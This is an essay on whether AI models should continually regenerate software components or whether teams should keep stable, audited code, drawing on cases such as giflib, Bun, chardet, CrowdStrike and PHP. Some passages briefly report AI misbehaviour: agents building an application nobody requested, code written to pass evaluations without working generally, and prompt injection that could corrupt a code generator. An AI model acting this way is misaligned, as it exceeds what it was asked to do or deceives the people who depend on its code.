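# Continual AI code regeneration versus stable, audited software

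## What is being compared

Continual code regeneration is the practice of having an AI model repeatedly replace a component's code with new code that does the same job. Programmers, or AI models working for them, ordinarily maintain software by editing the existing code, most of which stays unchanged for years. In *Disposable Implementations*, Treude (2026) calls code disposable once replacing it has become a routine alternative to maintaining it.

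The two practices rest on different ideas of what makes software safe. Supporters of regeneration expect a program that keeps changing to be harder to attack, and they expect replacing old code to remove its faults. Critics trust code that stays unchanged long enough for someone to examine it, prove properties of it and approve it for use.

### An image reader and its faults

Giflib is a software component that reads GIF files, the format used for many short looping pictures on the web, so that other programs can display them. The GIFLIB project, which maintains it, dates the code to 1989 and lists web browsers, game consoles, smartphones and probably cash machines among the places it runs.

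The component's source code is text in the programming language C, which people can read and edit. A compiler, itself a program, turns that text into instructions for a processor. A running program is created when a computer loads those instructions into memory and carries them out. Each exact body of source code is a version, so changing one character makes a new version, even if nobody could tell the two apart by their behavior. A specification states what the component must do, in prose, tests or mathematical form. An image reader's specification would include the published description of the GIF format, the list of functions that other programs may call, and some rule for handling damaged files.

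A GIF file records the width and height of its picture, but a damaged file may contain more pixels than that size allows. If a program sets aside memory for the recorded size and never checks the amount of pixel data, it will write the surplus over whatever is next to it in memory. This is called a buffer overflow. If an attacker can use the fault to make the software do something its owner forbids, the fault is a vulnerability. (The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, but regenerating code can only affect the ones in code.) An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, in this case a picture whose surplus pixels overwrite exactly the bytes that control the program.

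A vulnerability can cause harm only if someone is able to exploit it and has a path to it, as the engineers' association IEEE notes. Attackers can easily reach an image reader, because anyone can send anyone a picture. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) describes an attempt to break giflib by running it on malformed images, a technique called fuzzing. The attempt revealed two faults, one of which allowed an attacker to crash a program remotely. In *CVE-2025-31344*, Pipping (2025) joined a public discussion of a buffer overflow reported in giflib, which was then 36 years old.

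The usual remedy is a patch, a small edit that removes one fault. Here, it might be a single line that compares the number of pixels with the space available. An audit is a systematic examination of one version by people or tools independent of its author. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets a stated specification under stated assumptions, such as that the compiler works correctly. Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body that a product, or the process that produces it, meets a standard. The body may ask for audits, tests or proofs as evidence. Audits and proofs apply to one version, so their value after a change depends on how much has changed.

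### From shuffled memory to new code

The smallest change leaves the source code as it is. Most common operating systems place the parts of a running program at unpredictable memory addresses each time it starts, so an exploit that relies on a known address fails. This is a mild form of moving-target defense, which means changing a running system so that what an attacker has learned about it stops being useful. The overflow in the image reader is still there, and an attacker may find another way to reach it. An audit of the source code still applies in full, including any flaws it found.

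A patch changes only a little of the text. An auditor can compare the two versions and examine the lines that differ, together with the code that depends on them. The rest of the earlier audit stands, although a small edit can break an assumption somewhere else. For example, if the patched reader now returns no picture where it used to return a garbled one, every program that calls it has to handle a missing picture.

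Translation into another programming language replaces every line of code while keeping the design. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite the giflib library from C into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many programs that would misuse memory. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the team automated the migration and kept both compatibility and speed, though the work still needed human oversight. Differential fuzzing means feeding the same automatically generated files to the old and new programs and looking for differences in the results.

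After a C program is translated into Rust, an auditor's findings about particular lines of C no longer apply. Findings about the design mostly carry over, and so do some of the faults. In ordinary Rust code, an attempt to write past the end of a buffer stops the program instead of overwriting neighboring memory. But if an image file gives a height of zero and the program divides by the height, the Rust version halts just as the C version did. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some classes of vulnerability in C persisted in machine-translated Rust.

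The number of faults that a new language removes depends on the software. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that a language like Rust would most likely have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed between January and mid-November 2026. An image reader does little besides move bytes around in memory, so Rust probably prevents a larger share of its faults. Rust is unlikely to prevent all of them, since *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports memory faults in Rust's own standard library, much of which relies on code that the compiler cannot fully check.

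Rewriting the component from its specification preserves the least of the existing software. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) proposes a strict form, in which the only authority for each new version is a frozen, numbered specification, not any earlier code. The specification, the tests, and the interface through which other programs call the component stay the same. An earlier audit then provides almost no evidence about the new code. It still lists mistakes to look for, and any tests written from its findings will keep catching those mistakes in later versions.

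Regeneration can lose whatever the specification leaves out, and the same paper acknowledges that a specification may omit edge cases and unstated rules. In an example Treude imagines, programmers add a safeguard to a service after a failure in live use, but nobody documents or tests it. An AI agent later rewrites the service from the surviving documents, and the new code passes every check but lacks the safeguard. GIFLIB's maintainers seem to have this kind of loss in mind when they tell visitors, "Don't try to redesign it, applications beyond counting would break if you did."

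Translating code and writing it afresh both count as regeneration, because both replace the old code instead of amending it. They differ in what the generator (the AI model together with its instructions and tools) works from. The distinction is not always clear. In one project that Treude describes, AI agents replaced about half a million lines of code with a differently structured program in another language, but they used the old code, including its bugs, as the specification.

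### Why the question is practical now

Until recently, almost everyone patched large working programs instead of rewriting them, because a rewrite took a team a year or more, during which the program gained no new features.

AI has made code easier to write. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, cites the filing for the AI company Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to the filing, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average amount of code contributed per engineer per day from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and it does not state how much of the code went into use without human edits.

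Neither figure directly measures regeneration. A company could write 45 times as much code as before and use all of it for new features and experiments, without replacing any working component. Replacing code is harder than adding it in one respect, because the new code has to match behavior that people already depend on, including behavior that nobody documented. The evidence on replacement comes from particular projects.

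The largest well-documented case is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript and gets about 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic owns it. The project's own account, Bun (2026), lists a series of memory faults and says the team "could have kept fixing these kinds of bugs one-off in perpetuity". Instead, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. Gergely recounts in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the job took 64 AI agents 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, which the team would never have spent. The translated Bun has run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, since June 2026. Willison (2026) attributes the confidence to ship it partly to a test suite with a million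 assertions, which are checks on expected results. The tests did not depend on the language of the code, so they could check both versions of Bun.

Smaller replacements are cheaper. Stenberg reports that one of two recent AI rewrites of curl took a little over three weeks, at a claimed cost of $8,600, and turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) had an AI agent rewrite only the functions of a borrowed package that a project used. Across 180 project-package pairings, 64,477 of the 64,634 checks that had passed before (99.8%) still passed afterwards. At least one check failed in 14 pairings, and Singla and Davis warn that passing a project's own tests does not prove that the new code behaves identically on every input. Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, is gradually moving its image decoders to Rust,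 according to Antipov (2026) in *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых*.

All of these replaced a given piece of code once, and there is much less evidence about doing so repeatedly. Treude's review of practitioners' reports found one case close to continual regeneration, in which a researcher deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude rebuild it three times from written records. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The records and evaluations ran to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module. Treude concludes that nobody has yet shown repeated regeneration to be reliably safe or cheaper than maintenance. Cost alone would not rule it out for a component the size of an image reader, but for Bun, a fresh translation every month at the same price would cost about $2 million a year.

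### Three positions

The first position is that code should be temporary and that teams should replace it rather than repair it whenever possible. In *Regenerative Software*, Chad Fowler, a former chief technology officer, treats interfaces, behavior and evaluations as the lasting parts of a system and code as expendable. His rule in *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code* is "never upgrade code in place if you can regenerate it instead".

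The second is that people come to trust software that stays recognizably the same while they use, examine and fix it. Stenberg holds this view of curl, which he calls the result of time. Software that is stable in this sense still changes. While the AI agents were producing their Rust copy, curl's maintainers made more than 200 bug fixes that the copy lacked. Giflib is closer to unchanging, since by its maintainers' account it needs only occasional minor fixes.

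The third position is that code may change freely as long as the specification stays fixed and every version passes a check against it, ideally a machine-checked proof. Singla and Davis lean toward this position when they propose replacing trust in a package's distant maintainers with local verification of the new code.

They part on these questions:

- Does changing the code stop attackers, or does it only make them start again?
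- Do new versions repeat old faults? Separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, a tendency called correlated failure, and one generator may write every version.
- Does code become safer with age, as people find its faults and remove them?
- Can people oversee code that keeps changing? Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, imagine a financial firm that regenerates its risk software weekly, loses $50 million, and afterwards cannot trace the decisions behind the version that failed.
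- Can a certifying body approve a product whose code will be different next month?
- Can a small part that stays fixed, and that auditors know well, limit the damage that the changing parts can do?

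## The case for regenerating software continually

Chad Fowler's argument for replacing code began with servers. Administrators used to repair a server by logging in and changing its settings, so machines that started out identical gradually became different, and after a few years nobody knew exactly what was on any of them. During the 2010s, many companies stopped repairing servers. For each change, they built a new server from a template and deleted the old one, a practice called immutable infrastructure. In *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code*, Charity Majors (2026), chief technology officer of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, describes a group of unreliable servers there that kept setting off alarms. An automatic job now destroys the oldest of them every Tuesday at noon, so the engineers know that replacing one works.

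Fowler compares editing code to changing the settings of a running server. Each edit assumes that the programmer knows what else depends on those lines, and after enough edits nobody can understand the program without knowing its history. With AI, programmers can edit the code faster, but they don't understand it any faster. Replacing a component with new code, written from a description of what it must do, removes the need to know that history.

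The comparison with servers is imperfect because a template produces the same server every time, whereas a generator given the same specification twice will probably write two different programs. Fowler concedes in Heavybit's *Ep. #11, Durable Systems, Disposable Code with Chad Fowler*, a 2026 podcast interview, that AI code generation is not deterministic. His method therefore relies on checking whether a new program does the old one's job.

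### From one version to the next

Fowler (2026), in *The Phoenix Primitives*, uses the example of a module that charges payment cards. The team first fixes the module's boundary, which is everything it exposes to the rest of the system: the requests it accepts, the answers it gives, and the format of the messages it sends when a charge succeeds or fails. Other teams build on those formats, so changing one requires coordinating with all those teams. Anything inside the boundary may change, including the programming language. The module should also be small enough to throw away. At the company behind the to-do list app Wunderlist, Fowler held his fingers a few inches apart to show programmers how long a component could be.

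Next the team writes evaluations, which are checks that every version must pass. Most existing tests are unsuitable because they call functions inside the program and break when those functions disappear. Fowler (2025), in *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase*, recommends checking behavior visible from outside, for example that an account balance never goes negative or that data is unchanged after the program stores and reloads it. He admits that such checks are harder to write than the code, since most systems follow rules that nobody has put into words. Fowler's *The Deletion Test* proposes that a team find out whether it has enough evaluations by asking how it would judge a rebuilt system if it had deleted the old one. If it would need the old code, it needs more evaluations.

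The generator then writes a new version from the specification. Fowler is building a tool for this step called Phoenix. According to *Reference implementation for the Phoenix Architecture*, it splits a specification into separate requirements and records which code came from which requirement, so that when one line of the specification changes, it rewrites only the code that depends on that line. In this design, regeneration usually follows an event such as a new requirement or a problem in live use. Fowler told Heavybit that 90% of a system's code could now differ from yesterday's, but he added that this "might be a bad idea". In *Pace Layers and AI Integration*, he warns against assuming that everything should change quickly because it can. He wants user interfaces to change slowly, since people need to find the same button in the same place.

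The team now runs the evaluations on the new version and, where possible, on the old one. It can also ask for several candidates and choose among them. However, if the generator has seen all the evaluations, it may write code that passes them but doesn't work in general. Treude lists using the same tests to both guide and approve new code among the risks that need research. *The Code of Theseus* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents rebuild software libraries from design documents, addresses this by showing the agent 30% of each library's tests and grading it on the rest.

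If the new version passes, it replaces the old one, which the team can restore if something goes wrong. Because a version can pass every test and still do worse in use, the team monitors error rates, speed, running costs and business figures such as how much fraud the system catches. It also keeps a provenance record of the specification the version was generated from, the evaluations it passed and the reason for replacing the old one. This record can help investigators find the cause of a failure. Fowler imagines an incident in which it shows that someone updated the specification but checked the new code against out-of-date evaluations.

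Fowler (2026), in *When Does a Specification Become a Program?*, argues that regeneration loses what a team learns from live use unless the team adds it to the specification. He gives the example of a database query with an odd instruction that somebody added years ago after the query became very slow. A generator might reasonably leave the instruction out, and the query would slow down again. The team should therefore record the requirement behind the instruction, for instance that 95% of these queries must finish within 100 milliseconds, and let each new version meet it in its own way.

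### Does anyone need to read the code?

Fowler's most contentious claim is that people no longer need to understand how a component works internally. Programmers write readable code because somebody will have to change it later. If nobody is going to change a component's code, Fowler argues, programmers need to know only what other components can rely on it to do, and understanding the implementation becomes "optional". They would still read the code when something broke.

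The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez objects that a sufficiently detailed specification is itself code, so writing one takes the same intellectual work as programming. Fowler replies, borrowing a distinction from Hillel Wayne, that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs. Even a very exact description of a payment service leaves open the choice of language and database. Fowler also expects AI to draft much of the specification and keep it consistent, while people decide what matters. His reply shows that specifications differ from programs, but it does less to answer Gonzalez's point about effort. People still have to settle every case that matters, and the generator will decide the cases they overlook. Fowler accepts that an agent can make thousands of such decisions in seconds and that nobody will inspect most of them. In Tessl's *Stop Maintaining Your Code. Start Replacing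 It* (2026), he says that agents on one of his own projects built a second web application he had never asked for.

Fowler's view of old code has softened. In December 2025 he dismissed the worry about losing optimizations, saying that one nobody could express formally "probably wasn't real value". By August 2026 he was describing the strange timeouts and special cases in mature programs as partly junk and partly a record of lessons learned, and saying that a team must extract those lessons before it throws the code away. The later position is easier to defend. It also means that a person or an AI model must study the old code closely at least once before regeneration can safely begin.

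### Short-lived software as a harder target

Fowler also makes a brief security argument. He told Heavybit that someone has almost certainly broken into any Linux server that has been on the internet for years, and that frequent replacement guarantees a clean copy unless the intruder has also reached the template. He thinks software can work the same way. But replacing a server removes only what the intruder changed, so if the intruder got in through a fault in the template, the new server has that fault too. Regenerating code might remove the fault, repeat it or add another.

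In April 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier made a fuller argument, which he called an optimistic view, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. By instant software he means programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organization, and that the user may delete after use. A vulnerability in such a program lasts only as long as the program does, and outside attackers generally have no copy of the code to study. Because everyone's code is different, a vulnerability in one program may not help an attacker against any other. Attackers can now use the same exploit on every system that runs the same software, which spreads the expense of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. If each exploit worked on only one target, many targets would no longer be worth attacking.

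These advantages are weaker for a component that millions of people share. Suppose a browser maker regenerates its image reader every month and sends the same version to all its users. Attackers can download and study that version, and for the rest of the month an exploit that works on one user works on all of them. To benefit from diversity, the maker would have to send different versions to different users, or each organization would have to generate its own.

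The second arrangement resembles what Singla and Davis did when they had an AI agent rewrite borrowed packages for individual projects. The original packages exposed an average of 82 functions or similar items to other code, and the replacements exposed fewer than 6. An attacker has fewer ways into such a program, but it no longer receives updates to the shared package, whether malicious changes or security fixes. Somebody has to follow the original package, work out whether each fix matters to the local copy, and regenerate the copy if it does.

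Schneier himself says the outcome depends on several unknowns. One is how well AI can find vulnerabilities in a program without its source code. He expects that AI will soon need only a copy of the finished product, which would expose commercial software and any instant software that people upload to shared libraries. He does not know how quickly AI will produce reliable patches or how quickly customers will install them. He also does not know how many vulnerabilities there are, how hard the remaining ones will be to find, or how far attackers will cooperate.

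His other two unknowns matter most for regeneration. Schneier wrote in April that AI-written instant software was "generally filled with vulnerabilities", partly because the people requesting it did not understand security. He thought the models were improving but could not tell how far they would go. Each regeneration can introduce new vulnerabilities, so a team that regenerates often depends more on how much the models improve than a team that keeps its code does. Schneier also doubts whether anyone will ever fully stop attackers from manipulating AI systems, for example by hiding instructions in material the systems read. An attacker who gained control of a generator could put a fault in every version it wrote.

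He also warns that lots of instant software "will live on networks for a long time". A program that someone generated in an afternoon and forgot to delete would not be protected by being short-lived. Unlike giflib, it would probably have no maintainer and no outsiders looking for its faults.

### Automating variety

Security researchers had the idea of giving each user a different program long before AI could write one. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, discuss it in June 2026 as one of 16 defenses that AI agents might make practical. In software diversification, a defender produces many variants of a program that differ in such things as memory layout or the choice of processor instructions. Ciocarlie and colleagues list four obstacles:

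- The changes must come faster than an attacker can adapt, often within seconds, and people cannot reconfigure a system that quickly.
- The work requires knowledge of compilers, operating software or networks that few people have.
- Every system has its own performance limits and dependencies, so a scheme designed for one rarely suits another.
- Designers must balance security against speed, compatibility and ease of verification, and nobody has found an efficient procedure for deciding what to vary, how often and at what cost.

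Ciocarlie and colleagues write that agents able to analyze a system, generate variants and schedule the changes "can make moving target defense practical". They built no such system and ran no experiment, so this is a forecast. The forecast is most convincing about expertise and about fitting the defense to each system, because one agent can apply the same specialist knowledge to thousands of programs. It is less convincing about speed if the variants are newly written code. Singla and Davis report that Claude took an hour to write a 1,400-line converter for mathematical formulas, so a defender who wanted a change every few seconds would need to prepare and test versions in advance. Ciocarlie and colleagues do not explain how agents would solve the design problem in the last obstacle. They also caution that the agents' output needs verification because it varies from run to run.

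### Regeneration in actual use

Anthropic's Claude Code is the closest example of a widely used product being routinely regenerated. In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a transcript of an early 2026 podcast, Cherny says that the team has rewritten the tool repeatedly and that no part of it is more than six months old. Willison (2025) quotes Cherny's figures for 30 days of work in late 2025: 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, with Claude writing every new line. The net gain was only 2,000 lines, so most of the work was turnover rather than growth.

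Cherny's reason for the rewriting was to find a better product. The team tries an idea, gives it to users and learns from their reactions. Fowler's cycle changes the code but keeps its behavior constant, whereas Claude Code's behavior was changing too. The line counts also do not separate components the team rewrote from scratch from those it edited heavily. The case does show that a popular tool can survive having all its code replaced within half a year, but it provides no evidence about whether the newer code was more secure.

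Fowler's best example from his own career predates AI coding. Programmers at Wunderlist replaced much of a working system piece by piece, in several languages, without users noticing. He told Heavybit that they replaced about 60% of it in six months and cut running costs by about 80%, while Tessl reports 70% in three months and a 75% saving. In both accounts the gain was in cost, and the programmers replaced each piece once rather than every month.

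Most other reports describe a single replacement or ordinary maintenance. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* is the company's own account of the half-million-line rewrite that Treude discusses. The rewrite took about two weeks and left the company with 231,000 lines. The team ran the same tests on the old and new systems, but Treude notes that it had to throw away the first AI-written test suite because those tests checked nothing. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line over five months. That product "gets fixed" when it breaks, so the team chose repair even though it had no handwritten code to protect.

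Developers do seem to regenerate small, unimportant programs routinely. Ayende, in *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, usually does not read one-off code and finds it easier to regenerate it six months later than to maintain it, but handles long-lived systems quite differently. Tessl reports that some development shops already treat all their code as replaceable and never look at it, but it does not name them or give results.

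The proposal's supporters acknowledge that little of it exists. Majors used to argue that no test suite could make new code as trustworthy as code that had been in live use for two years. She now favors replaceable code behind stable interfaces, but she told an audience in spring 2026 that the tools for it "do not exist yet". Fowler told Heavybit that his reference implementation "doesn't work very well yet". In August 2026 he wrote that he had not seen a substantial system in live use that could discard arbitrary parts of itself and reliably regenerate them. He recommends starting with one component and working on it until deleting its code is "boring".

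### What has to be true

Regeneration can replace maintenance only if evaluations catch nearly every loss of important behavior. The whole cycle, including writing the evaluations and keeping the specification up to date, must also cost less than repairing the old code.

The security argument has four further requirements. New versions must contain no more exploitable faults than the ones they replace, or frequent replacement will give attackers a steady supply of new faults. The faults must also differ from version to version. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that variety among AI-written programs can improve reliability but does not remove correlated failures. Each replacement must be installed before attackers, who also have AI, can find a fault in the old version and build an exploit for it. The generator and its evaluations must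 be harder to corrupt than the generated code, because anyone who controls them controls every later version.

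## The case for keeping audited software stable

Defenders of stable software point out that after each regeneration, a team has to show again that the component works and is no easier to attack than before. If the team keeps its code, it can continue to use what it has already learned about it. Defenders also argue that old code contains lessons nobody wrote down, and that changing a working system is a common way to break it.

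### Evidence belongs to a version

Suppose a company has used one version of an image reader for five years. An auditor has examined it, engineers have fuzzed it, and it has displayed millions of pictures for customers. The company then replaces it with a newly generated version that meets the same specification.

The auditor may have found that the old program multiplies a picture's width by its height and checks the result before setting aside memory. The new program might make that check elsewhere or omit it, and the auditor has to examine the new code to find out. The engineers can rerun their test files on the new version in minutes, but the collection suits the old program's structure, because a fuzzer usually builds it by keeping each file that makes the program run code no earlier file had reached. If the new program handles very small pictures through a separate shortcut, few of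 the files may test that shortcut.

When a company replaces an image-reading program that has been in use for five years, it loses the evidence of reliability from those years, and it can't rerun them on the new version. If every picture has the same small chance *p* of making the program fail, the chance that *n* pictures in a row cause no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that fewer than one picture in a million causes a failure, the company therefore needs about three million pictures without one. This count restarts with each new version, so it restarts every month if the company regenerates the program monthly.

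This matters more for software with fewer users. A popular browser displays three million pictures almost at once, but a cash machine that displays a thousand a day would need more than eight years. The calculation also covers only ordinary pictures. An attacker constructs a picture to cause a failure, so a long record of normal use is weak evidence that either version would withstand an attack.

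Strictly speaking, a patched version also has no record of its own. But if the patch only adds a size check, an auditor can often show that both versions treat every correctly formed picture identically, so the old record still applies to those pictures. The same reasoning would work for regenerated code if somebody could show that it behaved like the old code. Until then, the old tests can be run on the replacement, but their past results don't count as evidence for it.

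### Lessons kept only in the code

In *The Flawed Ephemeral Software Hypothesis* (March 2026), the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch accepts that people can now describe a small program in ordinary language and get working code so quickly that they can throw it away after use. He rejects a further claim, often conflated with the first, that important software will become disposable too, and that people will keep the prompts, specifications and logs but treat the code as temporary.

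One argument for keeping audited software stable is that programmers discover many rare cases only after people start using a program, when bad data arrives or another system behaves strangely. New code may mishandle those cases in new ways. A team can avoid relearning how to handle them if it has saved the lessons in tests, logs and incident reports, but then it is maintaining a large, durable system even if the code is temporary.

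Each new version of a program has to work with records that earlier versions wrote, and code that is almost right can corrupt those records without anyone noticing. People who use the program every day also get used to its screens and shortcuts, so small differences between versions will feel like instability to them.

Supporters of regeneration sometimes answer that programmers already trust compilers to generate code that nobody reads. Kirsch replies that a compiler starts from a formal language with an exact meaning, while a specification in English leaves questions open, and each new version of the code may resolve them differently. Like Gonzalez, he thinks a specification exact enough for high-stakes software starts to resemble code.

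Kirsch expects software to become "malleable" instead: a stable version stays in use, and AI makes it much cheaper to change. His example is a payment system that must start accepting several currencies. If a team regenerates the payment module from updated prompts and past transaction records, the new code may fail in new ways when it handles old data. Under Kirsch's approach, the team has an AI draft the change, its tests and a rollout plan, then checks the result and releases it gradually.

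Fowler accepts much of this, but he thinks a team can move whatever is valuable in the code into the specification. Kirsch thinks code is where people finally settle what a program does in unclear situations, and doubts that a description in ordinary language can replace it.

Kirsch names several developments that would change his mind. One is critical systems running mainly on repeatedly regenerated code with no more incidents than other systems. Treude's review found no such systems. Another is regulators accepting a history of prompts and specifications as sufficient audit evidence. Bun's translation has little relevance to Kirsch's claim, because the AI agents worked from the old code and replaced it only once.

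A closer test is chardet, a Python library that guesses a text file's encoding, the way bytes represent characters. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer for over 12 years, released a new version on March 2, 2026. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he explains that he rewrote the library from scratch with Claude to escape a restrictive license and to improve its speed and accuracy.

chardet's *Changelog* (2026) lists a correction from 2017 for files that begin with a byte-order mark, an invisible character showing the order in which the bytes come. It stopped chardet from naming the byte order for such files, because that answer made Python leave the mark in the text as a stray character. The rewritten program gave the unwanted answer again, and Blanchard fixed it in April 2026. The lesson had been on record for nine years, in one line of the changelog, but no test enforced it. Five days after the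 fix, he released a new set of tests that would have caught the fault.

Fowler's supporters could reasonably say that the method eventually worked, because every later version must pass those tests. But the fault had already reached users, and nobody knows how many other lines in the old code did a similar job.

### Behavior that nobody promised

Hyrum's law, named after software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. These behaviors can include its speed, the wording of its error messages, or the order in which it lists results.

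A case from 2010 involved memcpy, a function in the standard C library on most Linux systems that copies a block of bytes from one place in memory to another. The C standard forbids using it when the two places overlap. The library's developers replaced the old code, which copied from the first byte to the last, with code that copied from the last byte to the first and was intended to run faster on newer processors.

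Programs must not use the C function memcpy to copy data between overlapping areas of memory. Suppose a program does so anyway, to move the letters ABC one place to the left. Copying A, then B, then C produces ABC, but copying C first overwrites B before it has been moved, and the result is CCC. Adobe's Flash plugin, which many people used to watch video on the web, had been breaking the rule without visible harm until the C library glibc changed the order in which memcpy copied data. LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* warned of corrupted sound and other strange faults. The library's developers marked the bug report "not a bug". In Fedora's *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, a contributor conceded that the developers were "technically 100% correct" but wanted a solution anyway, because many Fedora users relied on Flash.

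Blanchard's rewrite of chardet ran into similar trouble. He described it as a drop-in replacement, and it was right on 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 percentage points better than the previous version. But it also changed its names for some encodings, an undocumented change that could break programs that looked for the old names. Blanchard restored the old names as the default the next week.

The rewrite did better than its predecessor on the test files, but it also made an ordinary mistake early on with a file that programmers use all the time. Python projects list the packages they need in a text file, sometimes with a plus sign followed by a long code that identifies an exact version. The new chardet mistook some of these files for UTF-7, an old encoding in which a plus sign introduces special characters. According to NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.0.1*, this broke tools such as tox, which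 programmers use to test their projects. Blanchard released a fix after two days.

Constant change might weaken the effect of Hyrum's law, because people can't come to rely on accidental behavior that disappears next month. The designers of the programming language Go deliberately made programs loop over its built-in hash tables in a random order, so that programmers wouldn't depend on the order. Continual regeneration could have the same benefit for behavior that varies from version to version, but it wouldn't help with behavior that happened to stay the same for 20 versions and changed in the 21st.

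### Failures caused by updates

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon software a small data file describing suspicious behavior to look for. The file referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st place. Because Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole system, and many computers crashed again whenever they restarted.

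Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Releasing the file gradually would have limited the damage, as it would have if the change had been a whole new program.

An update can also fail without anyone noticing. In October 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu released a version that replaced the standard "date" command with a Rust rewrite. When a program used the new command to look up when a file had last changed, it returned the current time. Ubuntu's automatic updater uses that result to decide whether an update is due, so it never ran. In *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*, Rainer-Harbach (2025) pointed out that a fix already existed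 and asked, "how will affected machines get the new version?" It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System* describes a user whose daily backups stopped for the same reason, with no error message. Reporting a file's date was a documented feature that a specification would have included, but the rewrite still got it wrong.

In November 2026, a series of outages hit large American organizations within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the causes they gave. Microsoft partly blamed the November 11 failure of its email and office services on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments, and Apple blamed an internal update for problems with its App Store and music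 service. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours on November 13. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), and officials found no sign of an attack.

The outage most clearly linked to patching occurred at the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage for the United States. On November 17, the agency lost an internal network that its staff use for classified messages. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted as expected after patches for PHP, a programming language that runs most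 of the world's websites.

The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not suggest haste. Senator Mark Warner blamed haste, though he was speaking about patching in general. In a statement quoted by ABC News, he said AI now finds vulnerabilities so quickly that organizations feel pressure to patch them "immediately, often all at once", on systems not built for that pace.

The November outages do not show that organizations should update less. ABC News reported that officials blamed old technology for the grounded flights, so leaving systems alone also has dangers. Outages after an update are also easier to see than the attacks that updates prevented, which nobody can count.

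### Waiting before installing

Many organizations wait a few days before installing a new release, and several package managers can enforce a minimum age. The delay gives other users time to discover whether the release breaks anything, and it also protects against malicious releases. In September 2025, for example, attackers tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages and published harmful versions under his name. Others noticed and removed these versions within hours, so anyone who waited a week was safe.

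The releases of chardet show that a mechanical rule can go wrong. On March 9, 2026, a tool that always installs the newest version at least seven days old would have chosen Blanchard's original rewrite, including the fault that broke tox, because the corrected version was only five days old. Waiting a month would not have avoided the byte-order fault, which Blanchard fixed only on April 7. Microsoft's hidden defect took even longer to cause an outage.

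CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, but that setting did not cover the data files. Delaying updates also works only if somebody else installs them first. If every user waited seven days, they would all discover the faults at the same time.

Security fixes are the hardest case for keeping software stable, because a published fix shows attackers where the vulnerability was. Google has reported that criminals use AI to work backwards from a patch to the vulnerability it removes (Grantham-Philips et al.). PHP's developers released an emergency fix for two critical vulnerabilities on October 21, 2026. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting them that same day. A website that waited a week to install the fix would have been open to takeover during that time.

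As a stopgap, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, blocked requests that looked like attacks on PHP. Governments and companies also took sites offline, according to Scribner's *Black October* (2026).

### Repairing code and replacing it

The PHP vulnerabilities are also a strong argument against leaving code alone. Every version from the previous ten years contained at least one of them. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, which remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits.

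The bugs had not changed since 2024, but researchers had become better at exploiting them. An audit's finding that a fault is harmless therefore depends partly on what attackers can do at the time, and can become outdated even if the code never changes.

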